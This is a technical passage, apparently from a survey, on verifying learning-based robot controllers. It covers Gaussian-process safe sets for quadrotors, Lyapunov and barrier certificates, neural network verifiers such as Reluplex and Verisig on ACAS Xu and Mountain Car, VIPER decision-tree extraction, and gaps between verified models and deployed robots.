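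Each measurement of the disturbance is the difference between the acceleration the robot measures and the acceleration the model predicts. The Gaussian process assumes that similar states have similar disturbances. Suppose that before any data the disturbance has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 m/s², and the robot then measures 0.8 m/s² exactly. The prediction for a nearby state, whose disturbance has a correlation of 0.9 with the measured one, becomes 0.72 with a standard deviation of 0.44. A bound of two standard deviations on either side runs from −0.15 to 1.59. For a distant state with a correlation of 0.1, the bound runs from −1.91 to 2.07, almost as wide as before the measurement.

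The bound can still be wrong, so Akametalu and colleagues added a check during flight. It relies on a theorem that every set of the form $V(x) \geq \alpha$, with $\alpha \geq 0$, is also safe if the bound is correct along that set's edge. On the ridge, the bound of 0.2 is wrong, but the robot can still stay within $|x| \leq 3$, or within many smaller sets. When a measured disturbance comes close to the bound, the program shrinks the permitted set by raising $\alpha$ to the robot's current value of $V$, and applies the safe control. This works if the program reacts while the robot is still inside a set whose edge the model describes correctly.

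### The quadrotor flights

Akametalu and colleagues gave a real quadrotor a 60-second altitude path designed to cross the floor and ceiling limits. On the first run, a conservative bound kept it within a small safe set. They then fitted a Gaussian process to the data, which produced a set that was too large. Five seconds into the second run, the quadrotor measured a disturbance near the limit and the program began to shrink the set. The next model produced a set larger than the first but smaller than the second.

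In another comparison, the initial bound was a tenth as wide and failed to cover the true disturbance. Under the ordinary override rule, the quadrotor hit the ground twice. With the check, it retreated to the state with the highest calculated safety value and stayed near it until the program had a better model. The theorem did not cover this flight because the model was wrong everywhere, and Akametalu and colleagues describe the retreat as the system's best effort.

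Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, extended the theory and ran three more experiments. In the first, the learner began in mid-air with all its parameters set to zero, so the quadrotor dropped. The program commanded full thrust at the edge of the safe set, which stopped the fall, and the quadrotor never crashed during the experiment. After about 40 seconds, the learner could make the quadrotor climb towards its target, and after a minute the quadrotor roughly followed a path that descended to 10 cm above the floor.

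The overrides slowed learning at first, because the learner could not observe the results of its own commands while the program was in control. Akametalu and colleagues had reduced this problem in a simulation of a pole on a cart by adding a penalty that grows near the edge of the safe set. The learner then needed fewer overrides and learned to swing the pole up sooner.

In the second experiment, Fisac and colleagues updated the bound during flight. After 10 seconds of data, a two-second computation produced a safe set that was too large. The quadrotor soon measured disturbances that were unlikely under the model, and the program kept it away from the floor. With 20 seconds of data, the program calculated a more accurate set and let the learner continue.

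In the third, they aimed a fan near the floor sideways and slightly upwards at a lighter quadrotor. Without the check, the quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly. With it, the program detected that the measurements disagreed with the model and kept the quadrotor out of the airflow. The model covered only height and vertical speed so that the safe set could be computed, and a separate controller kept the quadrotor level. The crashes happened because that controller changed the vertical force when it worked harder against the fan, an effect the model left out.

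Fisac and colleagues' formula for the override rule lets the learner act wherever $V(x) > 0$, which assumes that $V$ is continuous. This assumption is reasonable for a quadrotor above a floor, where $V$ falls gradually to zero at the edge of the safe set, but it fails on the ridge. A robot at $x=3$ can stay there forever, 2 units from a fall, so $V(3)=2$. Just beyond 3 the robot eventually falls, so $V$ is negative. The formula would therefore not override the learner at the edge of the safe set, even if the robot moved continuously instead of in steps. A program for such a system has to test the distance to that edge directly.

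### Lyapunov functions

A safe set shows that a robot can avoid failure, but not that it will reach its goal. A *Lyapunov function* $v$ can show both. It is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, and it has to satisfy a decrease condition under the policy $\pi$:

$$v\big(f(x,\pi(x))\big) < v(x)$$

If this holds for every state with $0 < v(x) \leq c$, and the motion is continuous enough, a robot that starts in that set stays in it and converges to the goal. The set is then part of the policy's *region of attraction*. On the ridge without disturbances, the policy $u=-0.7x$ halves the distance at each step as long as the control stays within its limits, so $v = x^2$ falls by three quarters.

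Perkins and Barto (2002) used this idea in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. According to Fisac and colleagues, the learner could switch only among controllers that engineers had designed in advance to be safe. If every controller decreases the same Lyapunov function, the function keeps falling regardless of the order in which the learner uses them. If the controllers are each stable but have different Lyapunov functions, switching between them can make the system unstable. Fisac and colleagues say the method gives solid guarantees but greatly restricts what the learner can do.

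Control engineers also had Lyapunov proofs for neural networks that adapt while in use. Xiang and colleagues summarise at least ten such controllers. The proofs typically show that signals stay bounded and tracking errors end up within a small range. Most of these networks learn to follow a given path, whereas a reinforcement learner has to find out which behaviour earns the most reward.

### Expanding a region of attraction

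Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, removed the need for a set of ready-made controllers. They start with a single policy that is stable near the goal and a rough model of the motion, with a Gaussian process for the model's errors. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Improve the policy using the current model.
2. Find the largest $c$ for which the decrease condition holds under the worst motion the model considers plausible.
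3. Within that region, try the action whose result is most uncertain, provided the robot is predicted to stay in the region.
4. Update the model with the result.

Because a continuous region has infinitely many states, a program tests only a grid of them and requires $v$ to fall by a margin at each one. The margin depends on how quickly the motion, policy and $v$ can change between grid points. For the ridge policy within $|x| \leq 1$, a grid spacing of 0.02 requires a margin of about 0.061. At $x=1$, $v$ falls by 0.75, so the state passes. At $x=0.2$, $v$ falls by only 0.03, so the state fails even though the robot is approaching the top. The test always fails close enough to the goal, where $v$ is smaller than the margin, so the check has to leave out a small region around the goal. Safety in that region depends on the assumption that the initial policy is stable.

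A policy's expected cumulative cost can serve as $v$. Berkenkamp and colleagues state that this works if the immediate cost is positive everywhere except at the goal. This holds without discounting, but with a discount factor $\gamma$ the value falls only where the immediate cost exceeds $(1-\gamma)v(x)$. The algorithm checks the decrease condition anyway, so a poor choice of $v$ makes the certified region smaller rather than unsafe.

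They tested the algorithm on balancing a simulated inverted pendulum, whose motor was too weak to bring it back upright from beyond a certain angle. The initial model had too little mass and no friction, so the initial policy pushed too weakly and worked only near the upright position. The learned policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. After 50 measurements, the certified region was much larger and still lay inside the true region of attraction, and the pendulum had never fallen during learning.

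### What the high-probability guarantee means

The theorem of Berkenkamp and colleagues holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. Like the safety budget of Feng and colleagues, $\delta$ bounds the probability that the model's confidence intervals are wrong, not the share of runs that fail. No run that starts in the certified region leaves it if the intervals are correct, but wrong intervals may mean that the robot fails on every run from some states, and 1,000 identical robots with the same policy would all have the same error.

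The width of the intervals is proportional to

$$\beta_n = B_g + 4\sigma\sqrt{\gamma_n + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)}$$

Here $\sigma$ describes the measurement noise, $\gamma_n$ (unrelated to the discount factor) measures how much $n$ measurements can reveal, and $B_g$ limits how large and irregular the model's error can be. With $B_g=1$, $\sigma=0.1$ and $\gamma_n=5$, raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% increases $\beta_n$ from 2.2 to about 2.8. Doubling $B_g$ instead, at 95% confidence, increases it to 3.2. Very high confidence therefore requires only a modest increase in $\beta_n$ in the formula, while the assumption about $B_g$ matters more and the data can't fully confirm it. An abrupt change, such as a foot slipping off a ledge, may violate that assumption.

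In the pendulum experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues found the theoretical intervals too conservative and set $\beta_n$ to 2. They acknowledge that the decrease condition then holds with high probability at each state separately, not at all states together. If 20 bounds were independent and each were 95% reliable, all 20 would be correct only 36% of the time. Neighbouring states in a Gaussian process are not independent, so the real probability may be much higher, but the theorem no longer provides a guarantee for all states together.

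Fisac and colleagues also use 95% intervals for each state. A guarantee for all time would require the probability that the bound is correct along the whole edge of a safe set. They note that numerical methods could efficiently estimate such joint probabilities for only about 25 points. In the flights, they checked only the current state, which they call a "useful heuristic effort" to keep the system out of unsafe regions.

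### The cost of more state variables

A grid with 100 points per variable has 10,000 points for a quadrotor's height and vertical speed, but 100 million for four variables. *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics* cites an earlier computation that took three days for four variables and describes exact computation as intractable above five. The grid used to check Lyapunov functions grows in the same way. Gaussian processes add computation time that grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so twice as much data takes eight times as long.

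Researchers can sometimes reduce the computation by dividing a system into parts. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) splits a ten-variable quadrotor model into one subsystem with two variables and two subsystems with four each. At 100 points per variable, this needs about 200 million grid points instead of $10^{20}$. The method also starts each new computation from the previous safe set and refines a coarse grid over time. The division requires parts that hardly affect one another, and the fan experiment shows how a disturbance can connect them.

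*Barrier functions* can avoid computing the largest safe set. A barrier function $h$ is positive inside a chosen safe set and zero at its edge. In a common form, the controller must keep

$$h(x_{\text{next}}) \geq (1-\alpha)\,h(x), \qquad 0 < \alpha \leq 1$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the robot can use up at most half its remaining margin in one step. On the ridge, with $h = 3-|x|$ and disturbances up to 0.4, a robot at $x=1$ may use a control of at most 0.4, so it begins to slow well before the edge.

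*Safe Learning of Quadrotor Dynamics Using Barrier Certificates* (2017) combined this method with Gaussian processes to learn a quadrotor's motion in three dimensions. To reduce computation, it tested fewer points in regions where the model was more certain. Someone still has to find a suitable $h$, and a poor choice gives a small safe set.

### Whether this counts as formal verification

Marzari and colleagues place probabilistic methods in a separate category from formal ones. The distinction is useful, but a result can be formal even when its conclusion includes a probability. PRISM proves statements about probabilities, and Berkenkamp and colleagues prove their theorem under explicit assumptions. The probabilities in a PRISM model describe what the robot may do, while the probability in a Gaussian process guarantee describes whether the model of the robot is right.

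A result of this kind can count as formal verification if the statistical assumptions are part of the claim and the program checks the bound over the whole region. The pendulum experiment doesn't meet that standard because its intervals were narrower than the theorem requires. The quadrotor experiments don't meet it either, because their programs checked confidence only at the current state and solved the Hamilton-Jacobi equation approximately on a grid. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that the theoretical guarantees depend on the exact solution. Unless engineers bound the numerical error, the calculated safe set may include states that are unsafe even in the model.

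### Learned certificates in 2025 and 2026

By 2026 engineers could train a neural network to serve as the Lyapunov or barrier function. Training penalises states where the required condition fails, so engineers don't have to derive a formula or solve an equation on a grid. Manganaris and colleagues list learned certificates, alongside Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, as a field with its own surveys. Learned certificates also include contraction metrics, which show that different motions of a system converge towards one another.

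A network that meets the condition at a million training states may violate it between them. Marzari and colleagues describe recent work, including papers from 2024 and 2025, that checks learned certificates over the whole relevant region. A sound verifier bounds how much $v$ or $h$ can change anywhere in a box of states. If the bounds are too loose to show whether the condition holds, it divides the box and tries again. Such tools are guaranteed to reach an answer only if they divide exhaustively, which can take exponentially many steps. Other recent methods accept a high-confidence certificate and monitor it as the robot runs.

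The change is greatest for systems that have reliable equations of motion but too many variables for a grid. A learned certificate still depends on a correct disturbance bound. If the bound is wrong, the robot on the ridge could fall even though the proof about the model is correct.

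## Verifying policies represented by neural networks

Once training stops, a policy stored as a neural network is a fixed formula, and a verifier can read every number in it, whereas engineers rarely know the robot's motion that precisely. Verification is still difficult because the formula may combine hundreds of non-linear units and the robot applies it again at every step. By 2018, researchers could prove statements about a single decision of a network with 300 units. For closed loops, they had analyzed networks with 32 to 40 hidden units over roughly 30 to 110 steps.

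### Bounds and cases

Each unit computes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant and applies an *activation function*. A common one is the rectified linear unit, $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0,z)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A unit is *active* if its sum is positive and *inactive* if negative.

Take a policy with one input and two units:

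$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x-0.5)$$

Here $x$ is a sensor reading between 0 and 1, and $f(x)$ is a motor command that must never exceed 0.6. Interval arithmetic carries the range of $x$ through the network one operation at a time. The first unit produces values from 0 to 1 and the second from 0 to 0.5. Subtracting the second range from the first gives −0.5 to 1, so the method can't prove that the command stays within the limit. Neither extreme can occur, because both units receive the same $x$, but interval arithmetic treats their outputs as independent.

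Splitting on the second unit gives the exact answer. If the unit is inactive, $x$ is at most 0.5 and the command equals $x$. If it is active, the command is $x-(x-0.5)=0.5$. The exact range is therefore 0 to 0.5, which meets the limit. But each further unit can double the number of cases, so 300 units could produce $2^{300}$ cases, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification* (Landers and Doryab, 2023) describes this as a choice between exact methods that scale badly and efficient ones that are sound but not complete. Engineers can make the efficient methods more precise by splitting the input range into pieces. For a piece of width $w$ above 0.5, interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of $0.5+w$, so one piece for readings up to 0.5 and five pieces of width 0.1 for the rest are enough to prove the limit of 0.6. The command never actually exceeds 0.5, but no finite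 number of pieces would prove this. The number of pieces also grows quickly with the number of inputs. For a network with five inputs, splitting each input's range into ten makes 100,000 boxes.

### How Reluplex searches

Sebastian Thrun's validity interval analysis (1993) was a forerunner of network verifiers. It gave each unit a range of possible values and narrowed these ranges forwards from the inputs and backwards from the outputs. If a range became empty, the assumed combination of inputs and outputs was impossible. Before 2017, dedicated tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

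*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. The user describes a violation, such as "$x$ is between 0 and 1 and the command is at least 0.6", and the program looks for values that fit. Any values it finds are a counterexample, and if it establishes that none exist, it has proved the property.

The simplex method starts with trial values and repeatedly corrects any that are out of bounds, while keeping all the linear equations true. A ReLU is not linear, so Reluplex stores two values for each unit, one before the ReLU and one after, and lets them disagree for a while. To find out whether the command in the example can reach 0.4, the search could go like this:

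1. Start with $x=0$ and a command of 0. The command is too low, so raise it to 0.4.
2. The command is the first unit's output minus the second's, so raise the first unit's output to 0.4.
3. That output no longer matches the unit's sum, which is still 0. Raise the sum to 0.4, and $x$ with it.
4. The second unit's sum is now −0.1 and its output is 0, which is correct. The answer is $x=0.4$.

This search never splits into cases. In their experiments, Katz and colleagues split on a unit only after correcting it five times.

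Reluplex also tightens bounds during its search. If the command is at least 0.6, then $x$, which equals the command plus the second unit's output, must also be at least 0.6. The second unit's sum is then at least 0.1, so the unit is active and the command is 0.5. This contradicts the assumption and proves the limit, again without splitting. On the aircraft networks described below, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the units settled all the others.

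No such shortcut can be expected to work for every network. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for all networks would also give a fast method for many other problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. They used one of these, called 3-SAT, in their proof. It asks whether some choice of 0s and 1s makes every clause in a list true, where a clause is an "or" of three variables or their opposites. A single ReLU can evaluate a clause:

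$$y = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

The result is 1 if at least one $q$ is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. A network that adds up $n$ such results can output $n$ only if all $n$ clauses are true together. The theorem concerns the worst case, so a verifier may still handle a particular network quickly.

### The ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to avoid other aircraft. It can advise "clear of conflict", a weak turn of 1.5° per second to either side, or a strong turn of 3° per second.

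These networks were fitted to a precomputed table rather than trained by trial and error on a robot. The developers of the wider ACAS X system modelled encounters as an MDP in which the aircraft only partly observes the state, and solved it in advance. For ACAS Xu, this produced a table of more than 2 GB of scores for the advisories. Because the table could be too large for certified aircraft hardware, developers fitted neural networks to it that take up less than 3 MB. Reluplex needs only a network's weights, so it could also check a network of the same kind trained by reinforcement learning, but the experiment does not show how such a network would behave.

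The prototype consists of 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds, and gives every advisory a score. The lowest score wins. Each has six hidden layers with 300 ReLU units in total. These are eight of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked:

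| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 unanswered | 110 hours for the 41 |
| Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 counterexamples | 23 hours |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | all proved | 7.8 hours |
| Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly: never "clear" | 42 | all proved | 3.5 hours |
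| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 hours |
| Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear" | 1 | proved | 50 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | unanswered | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | counterexample | 11 hours |

The 35 counterexamples were acceptable behaviour that the property wrongly ruled out. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so "clear" can have the worst score after a turn advisory even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample in the last row was a real fault, since the network's output differed from the table it was supposed to reproduce. Simulations had already revealed the discrepancy, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining.

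Verification time depends heavily on the size of the input region. The unanswered property in the table covers nearly every possible position, angle and speed. In another test, Katz and colleagues checked whether small changes to one particular input could alter the advice. The proof took six seconds when each value could change by up to 0.01, and four hours when each could change by up to 0.1.

Reluplex still far outperformed general-purpose solvers. On eight simpler questions with a four-hour limit, it answered each in at most 93 seconds, while the best general-purpose solver answered three. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that rounding errors in their program's floating-point arithmetic mean its soundness is not guaranteed.

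### Network verifiers by 2026

Many later verifiers replace each ReLU with a pair of straight lines, one below it and one above. In the small example, the second unit's sum $z = x-0.5$ runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and over that range

$$z \;\leq\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\leq\; \tfrac{1}{2}(z+0.5)$$

Substituting $x-0.5$ for $z$ puts the unit's output between $x-0.5$ and $0.5x$. The command is $x$ minus that output, so it lies between $0.5x$ and 0.5. This gives the exact range of 0 to 0.5 without splitting into cases, because the lines, unlike intervals, bound the output in terms of $x$. The result depends on the choice of lines, since zero is also a valid lower line but gives an upper limit of 1 for the command.

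The errors from these lines build up in larger networks. If the bounds are too loose to show whether the property holds, the verifier splits the input region or a unit and calculates new bounds for each part. The number of parts can still grow exponentially.

Marzari and colleagues describe tools that check single decisions as the most mature class for verifying reinforcement learning policies. Their 2026 table includes α,β-CROWN, which works with linear bounds, and Marabou, which developed out of Reluplex. A shared format, VNN-LIB, lets engineers give the same property to different verifiers. Researchers compare the tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, which α,β-CROWN won each year from 2021 to 2024. The ACAS Xu networks became a standard benchmark in the competition.

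*Conv-Reluplex* (2026) applies the Reluplex approach to convolutional networks, which process images. Transformers, the architecture behind many recent robot policies, are harder to verify. Marzari and colleagues list one verifier for transformers, but it checks only robustness to small input changes, and they consider it not ready for reinforcement learning policies.

### Safe decisions and unsafe paths

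A proof about single decisions can leave open whether a policy prevents collisions. The third ACAS Xu property covers intruders straight ahead at a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with the aircraft flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. They approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or faster, so they meet in less than a second. Even a strong turn that starts immediately moves the aircraft sideways by only about 22 feet in that time. Not reporting "clear" is correct, but the advice comes too late to help, and the property doesn't require the networks to have advised a turn earlier.

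A robot can fail even when each of its decisions satisfies a verified property. For example, suppose a robot has to stay within 1 m of the centre of a lane, and each command $u$ moves it from position $x$ to $x+u$, where $x$ is measured from the centre. A network verifier might prove that the robot always steers left when it is right of the centre, and right when it is left of it. The policy $u=-2.5x$ satisfies this property, but a robot that starts at 0.5 m moves to −0.75 m and then to 1.125 m, which is beyond the 1 m limit.

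A closed-loop verifier therefore has to combine the network with a model of the motion and calculate where the robot can go. Bounding each component separately produces large errors. With the gentler policy $u=-0.5x$, a robot that starts within 1 m of the centre halves its distance at every step. Interval arithmetic adds commands between −0.5 and 0.5 to positions between −1 and 1, which gives −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps, the computed bound on the distance is 58 m, although the true maximum is about 1 mm. A useful method has to keep track of which command belongs to which position.

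### Closed loops with ReLU networks

Dutta and colleagues (2018), in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Feedforward Neural Networks*, used mixed-integer linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression when some variables can only be 0 or 1. One such variable $b$ can record whether a unit is active. If $z$ is the unit's sum, $y$ is its output and $M$ is a number larger than either can be, the constraints are

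$$y \geq 0, \qquad y \geq z, \qquad y \leq z + M(1-b), \qquad y \leq Mb$$

The constraints force $y$ to equal $z$ when $b=1$ and to equal 0 when $b=0$. A solver can then find the exact range of the network's output. To reduce the work, Dutta and colleagues alternated this slow search with a faster one that moves step by step towards larger outputs, so the solver only has to check whether a still larger output exists. Dutta and colleagues used the resulting ranges to compute the states that a robot or other system controlled by a network can reach over time.

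*Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2018) considers a robot that senses its surroundings with a laser range scanner. The robot acts on distance readings instead of its position, so the verifier also has to model the scanner. For example, a beam pointing straight at a wall at $x=5$ measures $5-x$, where $x$ is the robot's coordinate. Once the robot moves sideways past the end of the wall, the beam hits something else and a different formula applies.

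Sun and colleagues divide the floor into regions within which every beam keeps hitting the same surface, so the readings are a linear function of position plus a constant. The boundaries are lines through the corners of obstacles, parallel to the beams. The number of regions grows quickly as corners and beams are added. The verification then works on a finite abstraction:

1. Treat each region, combined with a range of any other state variables such as speed, as one abstract state. Begin by assuming that the robot can move from any abstract state to any other.
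2. For each pair, check whether the network and the robot's dynamics allow the move, and delete the move if they don't.
3. Mark the states that touch an obstacle as unsafe, then mark every state from which the robot may reach one of them, and repeat until nothing changes.

The robot is safe if it starts in any unmarked state. Step 2 takes most of the effort. One solver proposes which ReLU units are active, and another checks whether any position and command fit the proposal. If none do, the second solver returns a short reason that rules out many similar proposals. Sun and colleagues also check groups of regions together before checking individual ones.

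The result holds for any length of time, because the calculation continues until the set of unsafe states stops growing. It applies to a robot with linear dynamics, a scanner that always faces the same way, and a map with fixed obstacles. Sun and colleagues suggest a quadrotor that doesn't rotate as a realistic example. If someone moves an obstacle, engineers have to repeat the analysis with a new map.

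### Verisig and networks with smooth units

Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, verified networks that use the sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, instead of ReLU. The sigmoid is a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1, so it has no straight pieces to split on. It does satisfy a simple differential equation. If $g(t)=\sigma(tz)$, then

$$g(0) = 0.5, \qquad \frac{dg}{dt} = z\,g\,(1-g), \qquad g(1) = \sigma(z)$$

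For example, when $z=2$, $g$ rises from 0.5 to 0.88 as $t$ runs from 0 to 1. Verisig replaces each unit in the network's hidden layers with one of these equations. The robot stands still while this artificial time runs for each layer in turn, and the last layer gives the command. The policy and the robot's physics form a single hybrid system, which existing tools can analyse.

Ivanov and colleagues used Flow\*, a reachability tool that represents sets of states as polynomials plus an error margin. The polynomials keep much of the relationship between position and command that intervals lose. The error margins can still grow too large for Flow\* to reach an answer, so the method is sound but not complete.

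They tested Verisig on two simulated systems:

| | Mountain Car | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| How the network was trained | reinforcement learning | to imitate a controller that plans ahead with a model |
| Hidden layers | 2 with 16 units each | 2 with 20 units each |
| State variables | 2 | 6 |
| Requirement | climb the hill with a reward of at least 90 | stay within 0.32 m of a planned path |
| Horizon | up to 112 steps | 30 steps |
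| Parts of the starting region | 13, of which 12 verified | 16, all verified |
| Time per verified part | 8 to 24 minutes | 11 to 59 minutes |
| Total for verified parts | 3 hours | 7.5 hours |

Mountain Car is a standard test for reinforcement learning. The car's engine is too weak to drive it straight up a hill, so the car must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. The reward is 100 for reaching the top, minus a small penalty for every use of the engine. The task is usually considered solved if the average reward is at least 90 over 100 attempts from random starting positions between −0.6 and −0.4.

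Verisig proved that the car earns at least 90 from every starting position between −0.59 and −0.4. It could not prove this for positions between −0.6 and −0.59, and Ivanov and colleagues then found that a car starting at −0.6 earns only 88. About five in 100 random starts fall in this range. If all five earned 88 and the other 95 averaged 91, the average would be 90.85, and the car would pass the usual test. Ivanov and colleagues suggest retraining the network with more starts from this range.

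They had to divide the starting region because the network uses the engine very differently from different positions, which makes the error margins grow. The quadrotor's network caused another difficulty because it chooses among eight fixed actions. Whenever a set of states leads to several actions, Flow\* has to follow each one separately, so the number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

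A further test compared Verisig with mixed-integer programming on single decisions by networks with two to ten layers and 16 to 128 units per layer. Mixed-integer programming, with each sigmoid replaced by about 100 line segments, was faster for networks with few layers, but its running time grew exponentially with the number of layers, while Verisig's grew linearly.

Ivanov and colleagues call their paper the first to verify closed loops with deep network controllers, which overlooks a study that Sun and colleagues published a month earlier. Another earlier paper, *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (2018), translated closed-loop questions about neural controllers into a form that dReal, a solver for non-linear arithmetic, could check.

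### Verifying a decision tree instead

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presents VIPER, an algorithm that trains a decision tree to imitate the network and then verifies the tree instead. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the pole is leaning more than 2° to the right, and each path through the tests ends in an action. The paper's trees have fewer than 1,000 nodes and therefore at most 500 paths, whereas the number of cases in a network can double with every unit.

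VIPER builds on an imitation method called DAGGER and works in rounds:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits. In the first round this is the network, and afterwards it is the latest tree.
2. Add these states to the collected data, together with the action the network would choose in each.
3. Draw a sample of the data in which states where a mistake is costly appear more often.
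4. Fit a new tree to the sample.

At the end, it keeps the tree that performs best. The weight of a state $s$ in the third step comes from the network's Q-values:

$$w(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

If the best and worst actions at the edge of a staircase have values of 8 and −92, that state gets a weight of 100. A state on open floor with values of 8 and 7 gets a weight of 1. More of the tree's questions therefore concern states near the stairs. With this weighting, Bastani and colleagues obtained trees about a tenth the size of those from DAGGER.

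"Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction", which introduced VIPER, proves a bound on how much worse an extracted policy can perform than the original network. The proof requires a mathematical property that decision trees lack, so the bound doesn't cover VIPER's trees. This does not affect the verification, which examines the finished tree.

In one proof, Bastani and colleagues verify a decision-tree policy for a simplified version of the video game Pong, in which a paddle has to keep a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. The ball moves in straight lines and each leaf of the tree covers a region with straight edges, so the closed-loop system is piecewise linear. The verifier checks that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. The same argument applies each time the ball returns, so the paddle can play forever without losing.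 The first check found a counterexample, which they removed by making the paddle slightly longer, which changed the game but not the policy.

They also studied cart-pole, in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. They replaced the physics with a linear approximation and checked only the first ten steps, or a fifth of a second at the benchmark's usual rate of 50 steps per second. In a separate analysis, they used a more accurate polynomial approximation to calculate a region from which the pole returns to upright.

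All these proofs apply only to the tree. The network can choose a different action in some states, so a robot that runs the network has no guarantee, even if both policies earn a perfect reward in tests. Engineers who want the guarantee have to run the tree on the robot.

*MAVIPER* (2022) describes VIPER as popular and extends it to groups of agents. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that VIPER works only with discrete actions and that people can't follow its deeper trees. Robot arms usually need continuous commands, so engineers would have to restrict these to a fixed set of values. VIPER's Pong trees received the positions of the ball and paddle as numbers. A robot with a camera would need another program to extract such positions from its images, and the proof would not cover that program, just as AJPF's proofs don't cover an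 agent's sensors.

### Closed loops in 2025 and 2026

Closed loops are still much harder to verify than single decisions because, as Landers and Doryab explain, the policy runs at every step, which multiplies the difficulty of checking the network once. The Mountain Car network has only 32 hidden units, but running it for 100 steps takes 3,200 hidden-unit evaluations, more than ten times as many as one decision by an ACAS Xu network.

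Marzari and colleagues report that tools which follow the reachable set through time become more conservative as the horizon grows. The tools can compensate by dividing the starting region into smaller parts, but this takes more computation. Temporal logic requirements also add computation, because the verifier must track an automaton's state as well. Marzari and colleagues consider such verification intractable for systems with many variables or long horizons.

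Researchers have improved the tools considerably since 2018. *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2022) cites a study that verified a racing car, a second version of Verisig, and annual comparisons of closed-loop verifiers that began in 2019.

Bak and Tran also applied closed-loop analysis to ACAS Xu. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, they analysed the prototype networks together with a model of the two aircraft. They found encounters that end in a collision, even assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every advisory at once and an intruder that flies straight. This result is compatible with the properties that Katz and colleagues proved, because those properties concern single advisories.

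Some researchers now train the policy and its proof together. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, estimate a system's dynamics from recorded data, then train one network as a controller and another as a Lyapunov function for it. A solver checks the decrease condition outside a small region around the goal, and a separate calculation covers that region, where such checks tend to fail. The method avoids computing the reachable set step by step, and its guarantee has no time limit. Hu and colleagues allow for errors in the estimated dynamics but have tested the method only on numerical examples.

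## Gaps between the verified model and the deployed policy

A verified robot can still fail, because the proof applies to a description of the robot and that description may be wrong. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, explain that a verifier needs three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to prove. Each input can differ from the robot that engineers deploy:

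| Input | How it can differ |
|---|---|
| Environment model | The real motion or surroundings don't match the model |
| | The model leaves out perception |
| | The model leaves out states that affect the result |
| System model | Engineers verify a substitute for the running policy |
| | The policy keeps learning after the proof |
| | The software or its arithmetic differs from the mathematics |
| Property | The specification is incomplete |

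Seshia and colleagues listed five challenges for verifying AI systems, mainly with driverless cars in mind. Three concern the inputs to verification: modelling the environment, writing the specification, and modelling a system that learns. The other two are building tools that can handle such systems and designing systems that are correct from the start. They thought the design challenge was perhaps the hardest, and doubted that anyone could meet it for driverless cars.

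### Wrong dynamics or surroundings

Suppose a robot has to stay within 1 m of the centre of a lane. In the model, a command $u$ moves it from position $x$ to $x+u$, and the policy is $u=-1.2x$. Each step therefore takes the robot to the other side of the centre, at a fifth of its previous distance. A robot that starts at 0.5 m is within 1 mm of the centre after four steps, and a verifier can easily prove that it stays in the lane.

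Now suppose the real motors carry out each command one step late:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - 1.2\,x_{t-1}$$

The robot now responds to where it was one step earlier, so it overshoots by more and more. On the ninth step it is 1.28 m from the centre. Measuring the motor's strength more accurately would not help, because the equation itself is wrong, unlike in the earlier braking example, where engineers had put a wrong number into a correct equation.

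Engineers traditionally guard against such errors with a broad environment model, which includes every behaviour that could occur and some that couldn't. Seshia and colleagues argue that this doesn't work for a car in rush-hour traffic, because the model would allow so many impossible situations that most of the failures the verifier reported would be false. Engineers also may not be able to list all the variables that matter.

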